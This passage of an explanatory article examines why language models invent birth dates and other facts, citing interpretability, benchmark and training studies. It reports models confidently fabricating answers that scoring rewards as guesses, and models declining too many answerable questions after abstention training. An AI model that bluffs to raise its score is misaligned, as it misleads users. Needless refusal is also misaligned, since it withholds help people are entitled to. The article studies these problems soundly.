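Even if the team had included birth dates, their test of encoding would have worked differently for them. In another example from their instructions, the text gives the basketball coach Adrian Griffin's birth date, his playing career and the team he coached before it reaches Wichita, the town where he grew up. A model that fails to connect Griffin's name with Wichita may still find the town through these other details. A birth date usually comes straight after the name, so the passage before it offers few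 cues that a direct question lacks. A model is therefore less likely to produce the date in the passage but fail to give it in answer to a question. Their position also made birth dates the facts most closely tied to the name in the synthetic biographies with a fixed order. Recall failures may therefore be less common for birth dates than for the facts in WikiProfile.

The long passages raise another doubt, which is that a capable model might infer the answer from them without having stored it. We can work out how often this would have to happen. Let $s$ be the share of facts that are really stored, and $g$ the chance of inferring one that isn't. The measured share is then

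$$s + (1 - s)\,g$$

For the least-visited pages, Gemini 3 Pro's measured share was 94.5 per cent, and the model recalled about 60 per cent of all the facts without thinking. If inference explained the whole difference, $s$ would be 0.60 and $g$ would be 0.86. That value of $g$ is implausibly high, since the team tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess, and Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14 per cent of the facts when given the same passages. Inference may well inflate the encoding figures somewhat, particularly for strong models, but it probably doesn't account for most of the recall failures.

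The two explanations therefore mostly apply to different people. When a person has a Wikipedia article, a wrong answer may well be a recall failure, and thinking could help. Some of the 77 birth dates that GPT-4 missed in the 2023 test may be such failures, since all of them were on Wikipedia. If the training text never mentions a person, the model has nothing to recall, and thinking can only add invented detail. It is unclear which explanation applies when a date appeared only a few times in the text, because the model may or may not have stored it in a usable form.

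### An experiment on birth dates

Settling those cases requires knowing how often each date appeared in the training text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled this by inserting invented biographies, which included birthdays and nationalities, into ordinary web text. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the resulting text. They also trained matching models in the same way, without the insertions.

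With such models, researchers could first give the text of each biography up to the birthday and have the model continue, and then ask for the birthday directly in several wordings. People whose biographies never appeared in training would show how often guessing succeeds, which for the day and month should be about three times in 1,000. If the model did no better than this on either test for people whose biographies appeared once or four times, the dates would be missing from the weights, as in the argument from rarity. If the model completed many of the biographies correctly but failed on the questions, the dates would be stored and recall would be the problem. Because a birthday is so hard to guess, even 30 correct completions for 1,000 people would be clear evidence of storage.

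Researchers should also put the birthday straight after the name in some biographies and near the end in others, and vary the wording between copies, because position and wording both affected recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. To test the effect of thinking, they would need to train the models further as assistants.

The results might not apply directly to commercial models, which are larger and learn from far more text. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often something appears relative to the size of the training text, so a model retains less from a single mention when the training text is larger. But larger models can also store rarer facts. The experiment would have to test several sizes of both model and training text to show which effect is stronger for a birthday that appears only once.

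## The third explanation: a familiar name is taken for a known fact

Rarity and failed recall can explain why a model has no birth date to give, but not why it gives one anyway when post-training teaches assistants to answer "I don't know". The third explanation is that something in the model normally stops it from answering questions about unfamiliar people, and it invents a date when this check fails. A likely cause of failure is that the model recognises the name from its training text but never learned the person's birth date.

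### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a check of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes the model's internal activity in terms of features, which are patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a sport or an apology. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, built from 30 million features, and traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. Because the resulting diagrams describe the substitute, the researchers tested the diagrams by strengthening or weakening features in Claude itself.

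One of their examples concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. When Claude ran as a base model and had to continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him. The diagram for the apology works like this:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Declining is therefore the default.
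2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to the basketball player. Those features activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

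If this explanation is right, turning up the "known answer" features should make the model invent a sport for Batkin. It did, and the sports it gave seemed random and included chess. Turning the same features down for Jordan sometimes made the model answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of his sport.

Other interventions fitted this explanation less well. Turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also had to push features far beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among those successes.

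The case closest to an invented birth date involves Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When Lindsey and colleagues turned these features down far enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

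So Karpathy's name had switched off the default, even though the model had no correct title ready. This is one answer from one model. Karpathy has also written papers, and the model may have stored one of their titles but failed to recall it. In that case, the second explanation would account for the missing title, and the third for why the model answered anyway.

### The same distinction in open models

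Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then looked for directions in the vector at the end of the name. Across all four types, one direction was active almost only for known subjects and another almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

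Two of their illustrations are about births. When asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, an invented player, Gemma replied that it had no access to personal details like birthdates. When the researchers strengthened the "known" direction, the model described him as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. In the other, Gemma correctly gave Akron, Ohio, as the birthplace of the basketball player LeBron James. With the "unknown" direction strengthened, it misleadingly said that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces, though it had just given his.

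On average, the effects of the two directions were less even than this pair of examples suggests. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, strengthening the "unknown" direction in the smaller Gemma model raised refusals to nearly 100 per cent, and removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced them. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, so Wilson Brown's birth date is an unusually strong example. Strengthening a direction meant adding a vector about twice as long as the one being altered, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

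Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the assistant. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, and post-training then links refusals to it. Strengthening the "unknown" direction also made the upper layers attend less to the name, from which they normally retrieve the requested fact. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore fail to recall a birth date it has stored.

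### Detecting an unknown name without declining

A model can also detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that separated invented subjects from real ones without error but made the words that begin a refusal less likely. Given "Capital of Norlandia?", the model had about a 99 per cent probability of continuing with "Nor", the start of the invented name. The part of the vector unrelated to detection, which mostly served to repeat the name, was typically about twelve times as large as the part that marked the country as fake.

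Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the model writes anything, each possible first token has a score, and the researchers calculated

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and $z_{\text{decline}}$ is the highest score of any that would begin a refusal. A model with a positive $\Delta$ nearly always goes on to answer. Although $\Delta$ was generally lower for unanswerable questions, it was still zero or above for 27 per cent of them, with averages from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst.

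The researchers then worked out which parts of each model push $\Delta$ up or down. The parts that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. This is almost the opposite of the account of Claude, in which refusal comes first and recognition has to overcome it. The difference may be due to the questions, since Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information, not questions about unfamiliar people. Refusal by default may also result from how Anthropic trains Claude, so other assistants may not have it.

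The wording of a question also matters. For *PHANTOMBENCH* (2026), Jung and Gonen made up more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, when it happened or first appeared, and where. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of answers that treated an invented festival, election, creative work or other named thing as real.

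| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked for a date | Asked for a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.1 | 20.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 4.7 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

When asked directly, gpt-oss-20b accepted fewer than one in twenty of these things as real, but when asked where they were, it answered as if four in five existed. It must have had enough information to decline many of those questions. "When was Wilson Brown born?" also presupposes that there is such a person, so the same failure could easily affect birth dates. Jung and Gonen left people out for privacy reasons, so they didn't test this.

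All ten models in this part of the study invented places more often than dates. That may be because many of the names contain a place, like Melbourne, much as a person's name can suggest a nationality. Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters invented answers to 36 per cent of the questions about places, compared with under 4 per cent for the version with 8 billion. But the smaller model also tended to decline more questions about things that do exist.

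### Facts that are easy to make up

Models often invent facts about names that can't be familiar, so recognition can't be the only factor. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the kind of fact matters too. Its test, SyntHal, covers 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or the country a landmark is in, with 200 invented subjects for each. The researchers asked four assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters these questions and counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

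For each relation, they also measured how well one simple rule could turn the vector of a subject into the vector of the right answer. Using real examples, such as landmarks and their countries, they fitted a linear map:

$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject's vector and $\hat{o}$ is the predicted vector for the answer. Each number in $\hat{o}$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $s$, plus a constant. The weights $W$ and the constants $b$ are the same for every subject in the relation. The researchers fitted the map on three-quarters of the examples and tested it on the rest with the score

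$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } \left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

where $o$ is the vector of the true answer. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high score therefore means that the map brings the subject's vector much closer to the right answer. In the examples that Lu and colleagues give, the country of a landmark scored 0.94 and the chief executive of a company 0.62.

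Relations with higher scores drew more invented answers in all four models, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that a map that works for every real landmark also produces something like a country when the landmark doesn't exist. One model, for instance, placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. No such map connects a company to its chief executive, so there may be less to compete with a refusal.

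The evidence for this is correlational. The study compares 15 relations, and nobody changed a map inside a model to see whether it then invented more or fewer answers. Relations that suit a linear map may also be easier to guess, as there are only a handful of continents, for example. Lu and colleagues checked this by controlling for six measures of how varied the real answers were. The link stayed statistically significant with five of them, but not with the sixth, the effective number of possible answers.

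Another weakness of the score is that, when the answers in a relation all have similar vectors, a map can score well without using the subject, by using the constants $b$ to return the average answer every time. The score may therefore partly measure how similar the answers are, rather than how much the model can infer from the name.

In the main test, the prompt asked for a single short phrase. When Lu and colleagues told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know, hallucinations fell to zero or nearly zero in most of them. Post-training also raised the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B declined under the main prompt, from 34 per cent in the base version to 80 per cent in the assistant version.

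The 15 relations did not include birth dates or birthplaces. Seven concerned ordinary people: father, mother, occupation, university, sport, playing position and musical instrument. If Lu and colleagues are right, a country of birth should be easy for a model to make up, since it resembles the country of a landmark. A year of birth should be easy too, because Heinzerling and Inui found directions for it in the name's vector. The day and month have nothing to do with the name, so a linear map could return only a typical date, and it is unclear whether that would be enough to make a model answer.

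### Half-known people

The third explanation makes a prediction that the argument from rarity doesn't. Let $p$ be the chance that a model can recall someone's birth date, and $a$ the chance that it gives a date when it can't. The share of questions that get an invented date is then

$$(1 - p) \times a$$

If familiar names weaken the check, $a$ rises as a person becomes better known. It may rise well before $p$ does, because a name can appear in many texts that never mention a birthday. This table shows the consequence with made-up figures.

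| Person | Can recall the date ($p$) | Gives a date otherwise ($a$) | Invented dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned in the training text | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Half-known | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Famous | 99% | 90% | 1% |

Half-known people get the most invented dates here. If $a$ were 60 per cent for everyone, the last column would be 60, 48 and 1 per cent, and people the model had never encountered would get the most invented dates.

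*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about long conversations, includes the closest test so far. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues used the same templates to ask models short questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline more often when the item was invented and to hallucinate more often when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some traces in the training text and so fall into a "dangerous middle zone", where a guess has some chance of being right.

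The comparison is, if anything, biased against this result, because any answer about an invented item is a hallucination, while some answers about real items will be correct. But the invented items may have been easy to spot. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte sounds more like a made-up artwork than "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, which is real. The experiment supports the prediction but doesn't settle it, since it had only 50 questions of each kind and none about anyone's birth.

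Jung and Gonen concluded that invented things can stand in for rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in their collection of text. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rates for invented and rare things had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for invented and common things. This correlation shows that settings with more refusals for one tend to have more for the other, but not that the rates are equal. Models could still invent more about rare things in every setting, and a benchmark of invented things would then understate the problem.

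Older figures from *Head-to-Tail* fit the prediction better. When ChatGPT didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 24 per cent of the time for popular subjects, 19 per cent for moderately popular ones and 12 per cent for obscure ones. Otherwise it declined to answer. These percentages are estimates of $a$, and they rise with fame. For LLaMA, the figure was 97 or 98 per cent in all three groups, as one would expect of a model with no working check. Most of the questions were not about births, and ChatGPT may have declined some that it could have answered.

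The evidence from inside the models also doesn't cover people in the middle range. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every subject about which a model got some facts right but too few to count as known. This made the two directions easier to find, but it excluded the people for whom the check should be least reliable.

A half-known name doesn't always lead to an invention. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models what they could recall about 4,685 people and things, and told them to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognise the name. Only about one model in eight could give a specific true fact about a typical gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the usual reply was "unknown". Having that option probably helped, as it did in SyntHal. Li and Shi didn't ask for birth dates, and their score gives zero to both refusals and false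 biographies. But they have released all the responses, so other researchers could check whether false biographies are most common for people whom only some models recognise.

Researchers could directly test the effect of a familiar name separately from that of a known birthday by repeating the experiment of Wei and colleagues with the birthdays left out of the inserted biographies. They would then train the model to decline questions it can't answer and ask it for the birthdays. It couldn't have learned any of them, so $p$ would be zero for everyone. If a familiar name weakens the check, the model should invent birthdays more often for the people it has read about most. If only the missing fact matters, the number of biographies should make no difference.

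## The fourth explanation: training and scoring reward a guess

If a familiar name can stop a model from declining a question, developers could train it to decline more readily. The fourth explanation is that they have little reason to, because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue this in the second half of their 2025 paper, comparing models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

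### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Scoring by accuracy alone gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

Guessing a stranger's birthday adds very little to a model's score, since a thousand guesses earn fewer than three points on average. Guessing a country of birth adds much more because it is easier to get right. If scoring leads models to invent birthdays, it is probably mainly because they learn to guess on easier questions and then do the same with birthdays.

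Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

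Most of these benchmarks test reasoning, coding or following instructions, so their link to birth dates is indirect. Benchmarks also don't change a model's weights. In their article for lay readers, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks influence models through developers, who choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores.

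Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable one, as happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5 mini answered nearly everything. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer.

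### Answering only above a stated confidence

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and to charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Suppose that a model has a birth date in mind and a 30 per cent chance of being right:

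| Rule | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy ($t = 0$) | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| $t = 0.5$ | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| $t = 0.75$ | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| $t = 0.9$ | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

The first version of the 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$. The correct value is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the 2026 paper uses. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score at any confidence above two-thirds.

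Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the penalty in its instructions, and that the benchmarks developers already care about should use such penalties. If the penalty is unstated, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and a level of caution that suits one penalty will score badly under another.

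In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results as percentages of questions, with no information about scoring in the prompt. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

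| Model | Right without the check | Wrong without the check | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For all four models, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but lowered the accuracy score. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore leave it out. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, all four models scored better with the check.

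When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. The check was a different procedure at zero, however, because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even though the question stated the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question.

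### Training on facts the model doesn't have

Post-training often includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on questions paired with the answers they want. If a question asks for someone's birth date and the model has already stored it, the example teaches the model to give what it has stored. If the model hasn't stored the date, the example shows it a confident answer to a question it can't answer from memory. The model may then learn to give confident dates for other people whose birth dates it hasn't stored.

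*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Zorik Gekhman and others, was an early test. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates at first, but the rates later rise.

More recently, in *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two assistants, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in several ways. They trained the models on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of general factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table gives average percentages of questions when the models answered from their weights alone.

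| Training | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, with "I don't know" for unfamiliar facts | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Rewards, with declining scored as wrong | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
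| Rewards, with declining scored as neutral | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Fine-tuning on correct answers eliminated abstention. It also reduced the share of right answers, especially for Llama. Wei, Yang and colleagues write that this training raises both accuracy and hallucination, but on average accuracy rose only when the models had retrieved documents. The loss of right answers fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that teaching a model invented biographies of new people damaged what it had stored about others.

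For the version in the third row, the researchers had each model answer every training question 256 times. If a model never got a question right, they replaced the correct answer in its training data with "I don't know". The rest of the training was the same, and the models gave far fewer wrong answers, so what developers teach a model to write about unfamiliar facts matters a great deal. The improvement could come from no longer teaching those facts or from teaching "I don't know". Separating the two effects would require a third version that leaves those questions out.

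This way of finding unfamiliar facts would work badly for birthdays. A model that guesses at random among 365 days has about a 50 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. The procedure would therefore treat about half of the birthdays the model didn't know as known, and train the model to state them.

### Rewarding abstention

The last two rows of the table come from reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, another program scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Both versions of the training gave a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −1. They differed only in the score for "I don't know", which was −1 in one version and 0 in the other.

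Suppose a model gives only wrong dates and refusals for some obscure person. If both earn −1, no response scores above average, so the model learns nothing. If refusals earn 0, the model becomes more likely to refuse. When one of the responses has the right date, both scoring schemes favour it.

When declining was scored as wrong, both models gave more right answers but almost never abstained. When declining was scored as neutral, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent, while its right answers fell by only 1.1 points. Qwen's wrong answers fell by nearly 49 points and its right answers by 4.1. This is the best evidence for the fourth explanation, because the two versions differ only in the score for declining. It doesn't show how much of a commercial assistant's guessing comes from such rewards, and the benchmarks weren't specifically about births.

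Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried other rewards for declining to answer, using Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. In theory, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 make answering worthwhile above 25, 50 and 75 per cent confidence, respectively. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut right answers more than wrong ones, by 6.1 points against 3.6.

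*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Some of its experiments used mathematics problems.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of "I don't know" can make it decline questions outside the training subject that it could previously answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Llama assistant got 83.0 per cent right. After this fine-tuning, it declined 91.3 per cent of the problems and got 2.4 per cent right. The version trained with a neutral score for declining got 84.6 per cent right.

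### When a model learns to decline everything

Reinforcement learning can also make a model decline to answer too often. *KARL* (2026) describes runs with the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in which models, early in training, began to abstain excessively and never recovered. Once every response to a question is "I don't know", all the responses get the same score, so the model has nothing to learn from.

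Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a common safeguard doesn't prevent this. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull the model back if it starts to decline too often. Let $v$ be the number that controls the decision to answer, and let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$. The strength of the pull is proportional to

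$$\sigma(v)\,[1-\sigma(v)]\,(v - v_0)$$

where $v_0$ is the value in the original model. The effect of the reward on $v$ contains the same factor, $\sigma(v)[1-\sigma(v)]$. If the model answers half the questions, the factor is 0.25, and if it answers one in a hundred, the factor is about 0.01. As answers become rare, the pull back towards the original model fades along with the reward that could encourage useful answers.

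The collapse happens only if the model would lose points on average by answering everything, and if the same part of the model controls whether it answers each question. Penalties for inventing obscure people's birthdays can then make the model decline to give Einstein's as well.

Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, penalties for errors made a model of 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model later recovered. Their proofs don't cover an ordinary transformer, which uses the same weights for answers and refusals. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with the same kind of reward, and it kept nearly all its right answers. Such training therefore risks making a model refuse questions it could answer, but doesn't always do so.

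A second problem affects confidence targets. GRPO, a widely used training method, divides the differences between scores by the spread of scores within each group of responses. If one response out of eight is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions, the wrong answer gets an adjusted score of $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50 per cent, even if the developer wanted a threshold of 90 per cent.

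Che and colleagues propose having the model always give both an answer and a confidence $c$ during training. A reward encourages correct answers, and the confidence earns

$$1 - (y-c)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a date with a 30 per cent chance of being right, reporting 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.43 and reporting 0 earns 0.70. The best report is thus the true probability. Only when people use the model does the software hide answers below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, this training raised accuracy and calibration together and let the model answer more questions.

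Other researchers keep abstention in training but adjust its reward. For models that search for answers, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) raises the reward for declining questions the model seldom gets right and lowers it if the model begins to refuse too often.

### The cost of declining

A refusal leaves the user without a date, even when the model's guess would probably have been right. Someone writing a pub quiz may prefer a likely birth year to no answer, while someone completing a legal document may not want an unverified date at all. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so even a model that follows stated thresholds well may have to guess what its user wants.

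*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 25 models decline to answer. Each question asks for a short overview of a person or thing chosen at random from Wikidata, a public database, and three facts about it. One example asks for Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children, and gives his years of birth and death to identify him. Every model answered ten sets of 150 questions.

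Three models declined about half of them: gpt-oss-20b (55.9 per cent), GPT-5 mini (49.7 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49.4 per cent). Robertson and colleagues warn that declining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness, and suggest that a model that declines should at least tell users where to find the information.

A model can refuse often and still decline the wrong questions. When gpt-oss-20b did respond, 49.6 per cent of its overviews failed the check against a description of the subject, compared with 7.7 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The benchmark doesn't show how many of the declined questions either model could have answered, so some of GPT-5 mini's refusals may also have been unnecessary.

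The ranking depends heavily on how many points a refusal earns. Each correct fact earns one point, and so does declining the whole question. After an adjustment for difficulty, GPT-5 mini scored 49.6 per cent, slightly more than GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 48.1 per cent and almost never declined. Without credit for refusals, GPT-5 mini would have scored roughly 17 percentage points lower and fallen well behind. The rule is also lenient towards fabrication, because a response with one true fact and two invented ones earns as much as "I don't know".

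*KGHaluBench* cites Kalai and colleagues as its reason for giving this credit. Anthropic reported a "net score" in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence. But Kalai and colleagues argue that extra hallucination tests will make little difference while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, and their 2026 paper reports no change in the scoring of the ten they surveyed. They also note that developers often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although its creators intended otherwise.

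### If a model can't judge its own confidence

A penalty can set how confident a model should be before it answers, but it can't show how likely a particular answer is to be right. Suppose a model can recall the birth dates of 60 people out of 100 and invents the other 40, with no internal signal that distinguishes the two groups. At best, it can learn to give each date a 60 per cent chance of being right. It should then answer every question when $t = 0.5$ and give 40 invented dates. When $t = 0.75$, it should decline every question and withhold 60 correct dates. A model that could distinguish the groups would give the 60 correct dates and decline the rest under either rule.

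The models in these experiments fall somewhere in between. Llama's answers from its weights were right 38 per cent of the time before the training by Wei, Yang and colleagues, and 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Refusing more questions at random would not have changed that share, so the model had some basis for choosing which to decline. The researchers say the training made the model better at recognising what it knows. The model may already have had part of this ability before the training, since Ferrando and colleagues found signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in base models.

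Those signals may be enough for a model to decline a question about someone it has no information on. When it has some information about the person but not the birth date, better scoring would help only if the model also has some sign that the date is missing.

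## Whether a model can tell a recalled date from an invented one

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if some signal separates the dates stored in its weights from the ones it makes up. The four explanations imply different things about that signal. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model should spread its probability over many days and change its answer from one attempt to the next. If the weights hold the date but the question fails to bring it out, the model's internal activity may favour the right date even though its output is wrong. If a familiar name has suppressed the refusal, any sign of confidence may reflect familiarity with the person rather than knowledge of the date. If scoring has taught the model to guess, the model may already have a usable signal that training never rewarded it for using.

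### Four signals

Token probability is the signal that takes the least computation, because the model calculates it anyway. A model that gives 12 May a probability of 99 per cent has probably learned that date, while one that gives it 0.3 per cent probably has not. But the probability of one date may be split between "12 May" and "May 12", and chatbot users usually can't see these probabilities.

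A tester can avoid both problems by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same date, whatever the format.

Researchers measure a model's self-rated confidence by asking it whether it knows the answer, or whether an answer it has already given is true. They often use the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the rating.

The fourth signal requires access to the model's activations, the vectors it computes while answering. Researchers record them for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations.

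A common measure for comparing such signals is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect signal gives 1.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared three of the signals on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They found that it matters where in the response one looks. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful token is the end of "Hartford", not the end of the sentence. For Mistral 7B, moving the classifier from the end of the response to the answer itself raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. These are the results at the answer's own tokens:

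| Signal | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the least likely token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of its answer as true | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The classifier's advantage mostly disappeared when Orgad and colleagues trained it on one kind of task, such as trivia, and tested it on another, such as sentiment analysis. The advantage carried over better between tasks that both required recalling facts, so a classifier trained on trivia might work on birth dates, but they didn't test that.

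### Right answers that never come out

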